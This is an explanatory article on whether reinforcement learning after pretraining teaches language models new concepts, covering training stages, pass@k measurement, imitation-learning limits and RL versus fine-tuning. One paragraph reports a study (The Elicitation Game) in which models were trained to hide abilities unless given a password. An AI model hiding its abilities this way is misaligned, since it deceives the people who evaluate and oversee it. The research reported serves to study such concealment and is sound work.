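# Can reinforcement learning after pretraining teach language models new concepts?

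## The stages of training a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by repeatedly picking a continuation. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of existing text. They then train it on smaller, more selective material until it can answer questions, write programs and work through problems. This later training includes imitating examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and the score of each attempt determines how the model's parameters change.

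RL has made models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it draws out abilities the model already learned in pretraining or gives it concepts and skills it lacked. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what goes into each stage of training and what comes out. The multiplication 17 × 24 can serve as an example for every stage.

### Pretraining and the base model

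A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model receives stretches of real text and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the sum, over all positions, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase this sum.

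Suppose a web page contains the line "17 × 24 = 408", and 408 is one token. If the model gives 408 a probability of 2% after the equals sign, its loss at that point is 3.9 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.02). At 50%, the loss would be 0.7. The update shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The objective is only to predict text, and multiplying correctly is one of many things that help. During this training, the model's input is always the real preceding text, even where its own prediction was wrong. When it later generates text by itself, it has to continue from its own output.

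*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers measure the computation in such a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Pretraining produces a base model. Asked "What is 17 × 24?", it may well reply 408, but it may also continue with "What is 18 × 24?", because similar questions often follow one another on worksheets. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

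### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the later stages. It keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase whose data are more specialised than in pretraining, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, but still include general text. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers also lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment, from its pretraining level to nearly zero during this stage. They often lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) as well, as Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*.

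*Olmo 3* (2025) describes openly documented models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to handle longer contexts.

Mid-training text might contain the line "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408". A model that has seen much text of this kind is more likely to write out its own intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. This helps because once the model has written 340 and 68, they become input for its next prediction, and it no longer has to produce 408 directly from the question.

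Mid-training complicates the comparison between a base model and its RL-trained successor, which is central to the dispute. Strictly, a base model has only been pretrained, but developers often release a mid-trained model under that name, as with Olmo 3. The "base" model in an experiment may therefore have already been trained on many worked solutions.

### Learning from example answers

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses. For their InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with answers that contractors wrote. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the more recent Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million examples, most of them machine-written. One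 example might pair "What is 17 × 24?" with a short calculation and the answer. After training on enough such pairs, the model answers the question instead of continuing the text as if it were a worksheet.

When the example responses come from another model, usually a stronger one, the procedure is called distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's way of splitting 24 into 20 and 4, along with any mistakes the teacher makes. Pretraining, mid-training, SFT and this ordinary kind of distillation are all forms of behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to act by copying recorded behaviour.

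### Learning from scored attempts

In RL, the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes each token as an action and the text so far as the state, with the reward typically arriving once, for the whole sequence.

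On-policy data is text that the current policy has just produced. Text from any other source, such as a contractor, another model, or a much older version of the same model, is off-policy. SFT generally uses off-policy data, while RL mostly uses the model's own fresh attempts, so its training data changes as the model changes.

The first widely used form of RL after pretraining was RL from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank several of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Then they had the language model respond to 31,000 further prompts and adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly. Lambert describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT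 model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model's advantage was in following instructions, hardly in knowledge. If the prompt were 17 × 24, a reward model would probably favour a clear, well-laid-out answer, and it might score such an answer highly even if it gave the wrong result, 418.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes that weakness for tasks whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name and kept the RLHF objective, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Suppose the model attempts 17 × 24 sixteen times, and five attempts end in 408. The program compares each final number with the stored answer and gives those five attempts a reward of 1 and the other eleven a reward of 0. The update then makes the five successful attempts more probable and the rest less probable.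 Nobody has shown the model how to multiply, and the program does not check the reasoning, so an attempt that reached 408 through two errors that cancel would earn the same reward.

### How the question arose

In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour pretraining heavily. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no RL. Crowd workers then compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

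From this they argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment training (their term for the later stages) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". As evidence, they reported that the model could hold a conversation to some extent even though the 1,000 examples contained no dialogues. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, the proportion of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are very few to teach a skill from nothing, so the model must have had most of it already.

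LIMA's test prompts, however, asked for things like travel plans and parenting advice. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) points out that such tasks mostly require a change of style, and that LIMA's results don't show how models improve at reasoning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the later dispute to the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis never defines precisely, so supporters and critics have often argued about different claims. LIMA also tested only a small amount of SFT and could not test large-scale RL on checkable problems, which was not yet part of standard training.

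Guo and colleagues reported that test in January 2025. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with RL alone, skipping SFT, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They used a template with instructions to put the reasoning and the answer between separate markers. The reward had one part for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the format. Each training step used 32 questions with sixteen rollouts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

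On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though no one had given it worked solutions to copy. Part of the improvement depended on allowing longer responses, as scores jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length.

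R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore followed a longer recipe:

- **Cold start.** The researchers collected thousands of correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. They fine-tuned the base model on the result.
- **Reasoning RL.** They ran RL on checkable problems again, with an additional reward for staying in one language.
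- **A second round of SFT.** They sampled many answers, discarded the bad ones (rejection sampling) and fine-tuned on the rest together with general material, about 800,000 examples by Lambert's account.
- **Final RL.** The last stage mixed checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

AIME scores after the four steps were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. In the first step, the base model improved from 15.6% to 59.0% solely by imitating a few thousand examples. This resembles LIMA, except that the solutions it imitated came from R1-Zero, which had found them through RL.

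Guo and colleagues interpreted their result in a way that fits the older view, so their experiment became evidence for both sides. They concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which RL unlocks. They also noted that the pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. On their account, the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL picked out and strengthened the good ones.

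One side holds that RL only makes the model more likely to do what the base model could already do within a realistic number of attempts (elicitation). The other side holds that RL can also teach the model behaviour or internal representations that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have turned up (acquisition).

Whether RL teaches new concepts or only elicits existing ones affects how labs should spend a lot of money. Lambert (2026), in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate that post-training and RL now take more than half of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic. If RL only elicits, pretraining limits what that spending can achieve, and beyond some point a better base model is the better investment. If RL also teaches, harder problems and more reliable checkers can raise that limit without a better base model.

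The stages of training have become harder to separate. Lambert describes a pattern that spread in 2026, in which developers train several specialist models with extensive RL and then merge their skills into a single student by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempts, and the specialists' predictions are used to correct them. The student can thus learn by imitation what the specialists learned by trial and error. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists.

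The answer also affects how well researchers can predict a future model's abilities. If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, researchers could discover most of them by drawing many samples from the base model. If RL teaches new ones, they would also need to know which tasks the developers rewarded, and for how long.

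## What would count as a new concept

Whether RL teaches a model anything new depends partly on what "new" means. The word has at least four senses in this dispute, each with its own test:

- The behaviour was out of the base model's reach, meaning that the base model would not have produced it in a realistic number of attempts. To test this, researchers sample the base model many times on the same problem and count the successes.
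- The model combines skills it already had in a way it previously could not. Researchers test each skill separately in the base model, then the whole task before and after RL.
- The network has an internal representation that the base model lacked. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a property of numbers or a type of chess position. Researchers have to look for it inside both networks.
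- The idea is new to humans. Here the test is to search the human record and ask experts, and the base model is irrelevant.

### Four examples

Models use tools such as calculators by writing a request in a fixed format. Suppose a lab invents its own format, in which every request opens with the same five arbitrary tokens. If the base model gives each token a probability of 1% after the ones before it, it will produce all five about once in 10 billion attempts. A short round of fine-tuning can make the model write them every time. The base model would almost never have done this, but the fine-tuned model has learned nothing about arithmetic or about when a calculator helps. The base model might have used the format immediately if the prompt had described it.

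Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, treat format and capability as separate things to learn. A format contains little information, so a model learns it early, while a capability takes more data. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens, so that quick progress on format is not mistaken for progress on the task.

Suppose a base model writes a correct solution to a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and RL raises that to one in two. Users would see the model solve a problem it had never solved for them before, but a million samples from the base model would almost certainly have included the solution. Unless the rare success was a lucky guess, the base model could already produce every step the solution needs, and probably had every representation it needs too.

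New combinations are easiest to see with artificial functions. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used one operation, f, that moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another, g, that adds 3 to the first digit and ignores any carry. For example, f(g(52714)) = f(82714) = 27148. Qu trained three small models on the two operations separately. They performed each one almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that required two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each. If RL then taught such a model to chain f and g, the combination would be new, even though the model could already perform both operations.

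However, the usual test, which checks for each part separately, can miss a skill that a model uses in longer problems. Qu also trained models on examples where g appeared only inside longer problems. After 300 of these examples, the models solved a few of the complete problems but almost always failed when asked to apply g alone.

Finally, a chess program might adopt a plan that no human has ever played. The plan could still combine familiar manoeuvres, or the program might have played it occasionally before its latest round of training. Far more often, a model learns something that is new to it but that people already know, such as long division.

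### Accessible support

There seems to be a cleaner way to define what is out of reach: a behaviour is new if the base model gave it a probability of zero. Mathematicians call the set of outcomes with a probability above zero the support of a distribution. But a language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Since e to any finite power is positive, every token gets some probability. So does every finite sequence of tokens, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*

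If an output counts as new only when the model previously gave it zero probability, no training could teach a language model anything new. Even an untrained network that gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability would assign a particular 200-token proof a probability of 10^−1000. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens during sampling, which sets some probabilities to exactly zero, but then whether an output counts as new would depend on a sampling setting.

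Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more practical boundary based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviour inside this set more reliable, while acquisition, which they call capability creation, adds behaviour that was outside it. The set depends on the base model, the sampling method, the signal that identifies a success and the compute available. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept and do not claim there is one correct way to measure it.

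They distinguish four regimes of post-training:

1. **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The base model already produces the behaviour often, and the training examples cover it well. Much training in following instructions, format and style is of this kind, and SFT and RL can have similar effects.
2. **Tail reweighting.** The behaviour is rare, but it turns up in a large enough sample, and training makes it common.
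3. **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not reliably get through. Developers have to change how the model produces its attempts, for example with a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information.
4. **Unsupported regimes.** The base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so RL has nothing to reward. The model needs new information, such as more data or better pretraining.

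Tail reweighting can raise scores abruptly, so it is easy to mistake for the creation of a new concept. Li and Liu analyse RL with the same kind of drift penalty as in RLHF. If correct responses earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the penalty has strength β, the optimally trained model's odds of a correct response are e^(1/β) times the base model's. Suppose the base model writes one correct response for every 1,000 wrong ones. If β is 0.2, the odds improve about 150-fold, and most responses are still wrong. If β is 0.1, they improve about 22,000-fold, and correct responses outnumber wrong ones 22 to 1. In both cases, the base model could already produce the solution.

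The boundaries between the regimes are not sharp. An ordinary language model is never strictly in the fourth regime, by the softmax argument, and Li and Liu treat that regime as a limiting case. A barrier can also be hard to tell from a very long tail, because a chain of unlikely steps still has a small probability of succeeding.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

The standard measure of what a model can solve is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected pass@k is the average of this last probability over all the problems in a test.

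The table gives the chance of at least one success for three values of p, the success rate per attempt. Pass@1024 is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 0.64, when p = 0.001, but only about 0.001 when p = 0.000001.

| Attempts (k) | One success in 1,000 | One in 100,000 | One in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.008% | 0.0008% |
| 128 | 12% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 8% | 0.8% |
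| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

In practice researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include at least one correct attempt. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual formula, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If five of sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 330/1,820, or about 0.82.

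Whether an ability looks new can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Wu and colleagues compared a small model with its RL-trained successor on a set of problems about dice. With four attempts per problem, the original model solved none and the successor solved 82%. With 1,024 attempts the original solved 48%, and with 8,192 it solved them all.

Researchers sample very different numbers of answers per problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) bases its conclusion, "RL sharpens. It does not expand", on 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The share solved fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after RL, a difference of one problem. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, counts a problem as beyond the starting model after eight wrong answers. Such a small sample produces many false positives. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or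 read the solutions.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) class a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below 2.3%, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failed attempts in a row. Their main example is a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes all five 0.24% of the time. If RL raises each step to 70%, the model completes the whole problem 17% of the time. They conclude that RL amplifies the model's ability at each step but creates the ability to solve the whole problem. This conclusion depends on the cutoff, because at a rate of 0.24% the original model has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 2,048.

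Larger samples reduce the uncertainty but never remove it. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and the starting model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts partly for this reason.

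Dragoi and colleagues suggest also reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of attempts are correct. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. If one correct answer in ten attempts is enough, the first model scores 99.9% and the second 50%. If at least 80% of attempts must be correct, the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%.

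### Is the distinction arbitrary?

The exact cutoff for counting an ability as new is a choice. An ability could count as new at 100 attempts but not at 10,000, so "new" may seem to describe the experimenter's budget more than the model. Qu calls such thresholds "reporting parameters" and recommends setting them before training and checking how the results change under different thresholds.

However, RL can reward a correct attempt only if the model makes one, so the underlying success rate, which is not a choice, limits what RL can do. With groups of sixteen attempts, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, 81% of groups would contain at least one correct attempt if the success rate were one in ten. If it were one in 100,000, only about one group in 6,000 would, and the rest would contain no correct answer to reinforce. What counts as "realistic" can therefore be judged against the number of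 attempts in the training run.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, support this with a proof. For each response, they divide its probability under the ideal policy by its probability under the base model, and take the largest ratio. This is roughly how many samples it would take to get a high reward from the base model by chance. For a simplified class of models, they prove that any algorithm in their framework needs at least on the order of that many samples, up to a limit set by the reward scale and the penalty for departing from the base model. A better algorithm can use fewer reward checks, but it still needs this much sampling. They also show that, under additional assumptions, exploring token by token can require less sampling, so the difficulty does not always depend on how rare the complete response is.

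The reward matters as well as the budget. Clay and colleagues trained a small model to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. A thousand attempts would almost certainly include it, yet RL failed when only an exact match earned a reward. When they gave partial credit for text closer to the quotation, the success rate rose to nearly 50%. So pass@k alone is not enough to predict what RL will teach.

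Another way to separate elicitation from teaching, without repeated sampling, is to measure how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues add up the bits needed to encode each training answer with the model's predictions just before it learns from that answer, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh answers. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough for elicitation.

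*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. These results concern fine-tuning in general and do not show whether RL elicits existing capabilities or teaches new ones. They are still good evidence that the two are different, even if some cases fall in between.

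### What the word "concept" suggests

Most of the published debate is about reach, measured with pass@k, and about new combinations of old skills. The word "concept" suggests an internal representation, though not all philosophers use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities, and Fregean senses (roughly, abstract meanings that different people can grasp). Psychologists tend to mean internal representations, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). Researchers who study animals ask both whether an animal's responses generalise across a category and whether representations drive those responses, according to the article *Concepts* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

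A model's behaviour can show whether it has a concept if concepts are abilities, but it is only indirect evidence if they are representations. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless given a password. Someone who sampled such a model without the password could conclude that it lacked the ability. If later training brought the ability out, pass@k would rise sharply, even though the representations behind the ability could have existed before that training.

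To show that RL taught a model a concept in this sense, researchers would need to find a representation in the trained network, show that it affects the model's answers, and establish that the base model lacked it. The last step is the hardest, because a search of the base model can miss a representation, just as a finite sample of its answers can miss a rare solution.

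## What learning by imitation can and cannot teach

A base model learns almost everything it can do through behavioural cloning, which means copying the choices of experts, in this case the people who wrote its training text. Knowing how far this copying can take a model helps us judge what RL adds.

### Errors that compound

A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to steer back from it. A system trained to imitate the driver will eventually make a small steering error. This puts it in a position that the recordings hardly cover, so its next error is likely to be worse.

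*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a learner's mistakes can compound when it imitates an expert. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would make Tε of them on average. Because one mistake can cause mistakes at every later step, the expected number can grow as fast as T²ε.

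A learner might have to report at every step whether a lamp is on. The lamp never changes, so the learner can repeat its previous answer, but 1% of the time it slips and gives the opposite one. In training it always sees the correct previous answer, so its error rate is 1%. After training it sees its own previous answer, so one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. A formula from Ross and colleagues fits this case. With T steps and a slip rate of ε, the expected number of wrong answers is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, which is about 0.5 over 10 steps and 29 over 100. If errors did not compound, it would be 0.1 and 1.

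The extra cost grows only linearly with the number of steps T if the learner is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to and can recover from its mistakes. If its error rate in those situations is ε, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to achieve this. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on the old and new examples together. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects the student's own attempts, uses the same idea.

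DAgger doesn't help when a mistake is irreversible, because u can then be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. Compounding errors are still a practical concern in robotics, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard remedy.

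It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that practice normally helps because the learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover, whereas a language model can only add tokens, not remove them. A model that reasons in writing can get around this by noting that a step was wrong and trying again, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do without worked solutions. Practice on its own mistakes therefore probably helps a model that writes long chains of thought more than one that gives short answers.

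### Knowledge the text leaves out

Imitation can also fail on the first step, if the expert knew something the recording doesn't show. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the right box every time. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert had been told.

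A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the correct probability is 50%. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which would be valid only if the expert had made the choice.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as causal interventions, which means the model may draw conclusions about what an action leads to, but not about what must have caused it. This makes no difference if the model can see everything the expert knew, as with the question "What is 17 × 24?", which contains all the information needed to answer it. But a doctor writing a medical report relies on an examination that the model can't see. A model writing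 such a report could state a diagnosis and then continue as though an examination had supported it.

The expert also never needs to peek into a box, so a model that copies the expert never learns to peek. RL could teach this if peeking were possible, since the model would win the prize more often when it peeked.

### Outplaying the players in the data

An imitator still need not be worse than the people it imitates, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page shows a sudoku followed by its solution. The person who made the puzzle could have started from the full grid and deleted digits, but a model that predicts the page from top to bottom has to solve the puzzle to predict the solution correctly. The training objective rewards solving it, though a given network may not learn how.

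Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a chess model can outplay everyone it learned from. They trained models with 50 million parameters on about a billion games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the text of the games without being shown the players' ratings or the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, but the third did not exceed 1500.

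The improvement depended on sampling at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options, and close to zero the model almost always takes the top one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that samples moves in proportion to how often players chose them plays the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature it plays the best move almost every time, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that matches the mixture of experts exactly and samples in proportion can never beat the best of them.

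Most of the benefit came from a few positions in which players tend to blunder. The lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Voting also helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1500, and they think this explains why the third model failed.

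This kind of improvement removes errors without adding ideas, and Zhang and colleagues say it is not evidence of novel solutions. If most players make the same mistake, sampling at a low temperature makes the model repeat it more often. RL could still reward the minority of attempts that avoid the mistake.

However, the networks did learn a distinction that no one had labelled for them. Zhang and colleagues mapped a model's internal activity and found that positions in which the outcome was already decided lay apart from openings in which it was still uncertain. If concepts are internal representations, this suggests that imitation alone can produce some concepts.

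### When the rules change

Imitation looks much weaker in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether skills learned through imitation and reinforcement learning carry over to new rules. In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The second task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones, such as "slightly left". Both tasks had text and image versions.

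Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal compute. They also ran two tests with unfamiliar images, one using red cards after training on black ones and the other using cities around the world after training in New York. The table shows the percentage correct, measured per step for the tests with relative directions.

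| Test | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards in images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

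More SFT made the model worse in every row, and RL made it better. Still, the paper's title is stronger than the experiment supports. A king was worth 10 in every training example, so the SFT model could do well without using the rule in the prompt. More varied examples might have taught it to use the rule.

The RL model also depended on the SFT that came before. When Chu and colleagues ran RL on the base model without SFT first, in the text version of the card game, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker could not score its responses. RL could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT on one rule, either. The model also had several tries at each problem, with feedback from the checker between tries. RL improved the score under the new card values by 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

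### Why RL disturbs a model less

In this experiment, RL training did no more than SFT to encourage reading the rule, since both used games with the same card values. A likely explanation is that SFT damaged the model's existing ability to follow instructions, while RL left it mostly intact.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this kind of damage directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, and tested each trained model on the new task and on unrelated older ones. As the new skill improved, performance on the older tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

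The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from their starting point. This was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B and C are both correct. If training only removes A and keeps the balance between B and C, the model ends at 75% B and 25% C, and its KL divergence from the old model is 0.92. If C happens to be the answer in every training example, the new model is also always right, but it ends close to 100% C, with a divergence of 2.3.

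Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point. This happens because RL reweights answers the model already gives, while SFT examples can pull the model towards an arbitrary correct answer.

They checked this with a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the same parity. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. They then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions and used it for SFT. The network trained on these labels forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL itself.

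The benefit of RL comes from training on the model's own output, and learning from failures matters little. In the science task, a method that sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones behaved like full RL. A method that used both good and bad answers from other sources behaved like SFT.

These results explain why RL disrupts a model less than imitation does. They also fit the view that RL mostly elicits existing abilities, since training that favours the nearest correct behaviour will tend to settle on something the base model already did. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier-scale models, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

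### When RL adds anything to the same data

In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed collection of human preferences, and the language model could learn from the same collection directly. Having the reward model score more responses adds no new human judgements, so it is puzzling that RL helps at all. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, training directly on the preferences and training through RL produce the same model.

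In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The direct route was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred summary in each pair relative to the other. For the second route, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. When GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries, the second route was 10 to 12 percentage points ahead.

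Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but getting out from any point requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A fairly small set of preferences may therefore be enough to train a reward model, which judges responses, but too small to train a model to write them directly. RL then trains the model to write by searching for responses that the reward model rates highly.

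If this is right, RL should stop helping when producing a good answer is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and RL's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point at most. They also scored summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. A model that has learned the references well enough to judge by them could also write them out, and the RL-like step gave no improvement in this test.

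In RLVR, by contrast, the checker does not have to be learned from the same data. Each time it passes or fails a new attempt, the result adds information that no earlier text contained. Solutions in mathematics and programming also tend to be much harder to find than to check, so by this reasoning RL should add most to imitation in those fields.

### Is human knowledge a ceiling?

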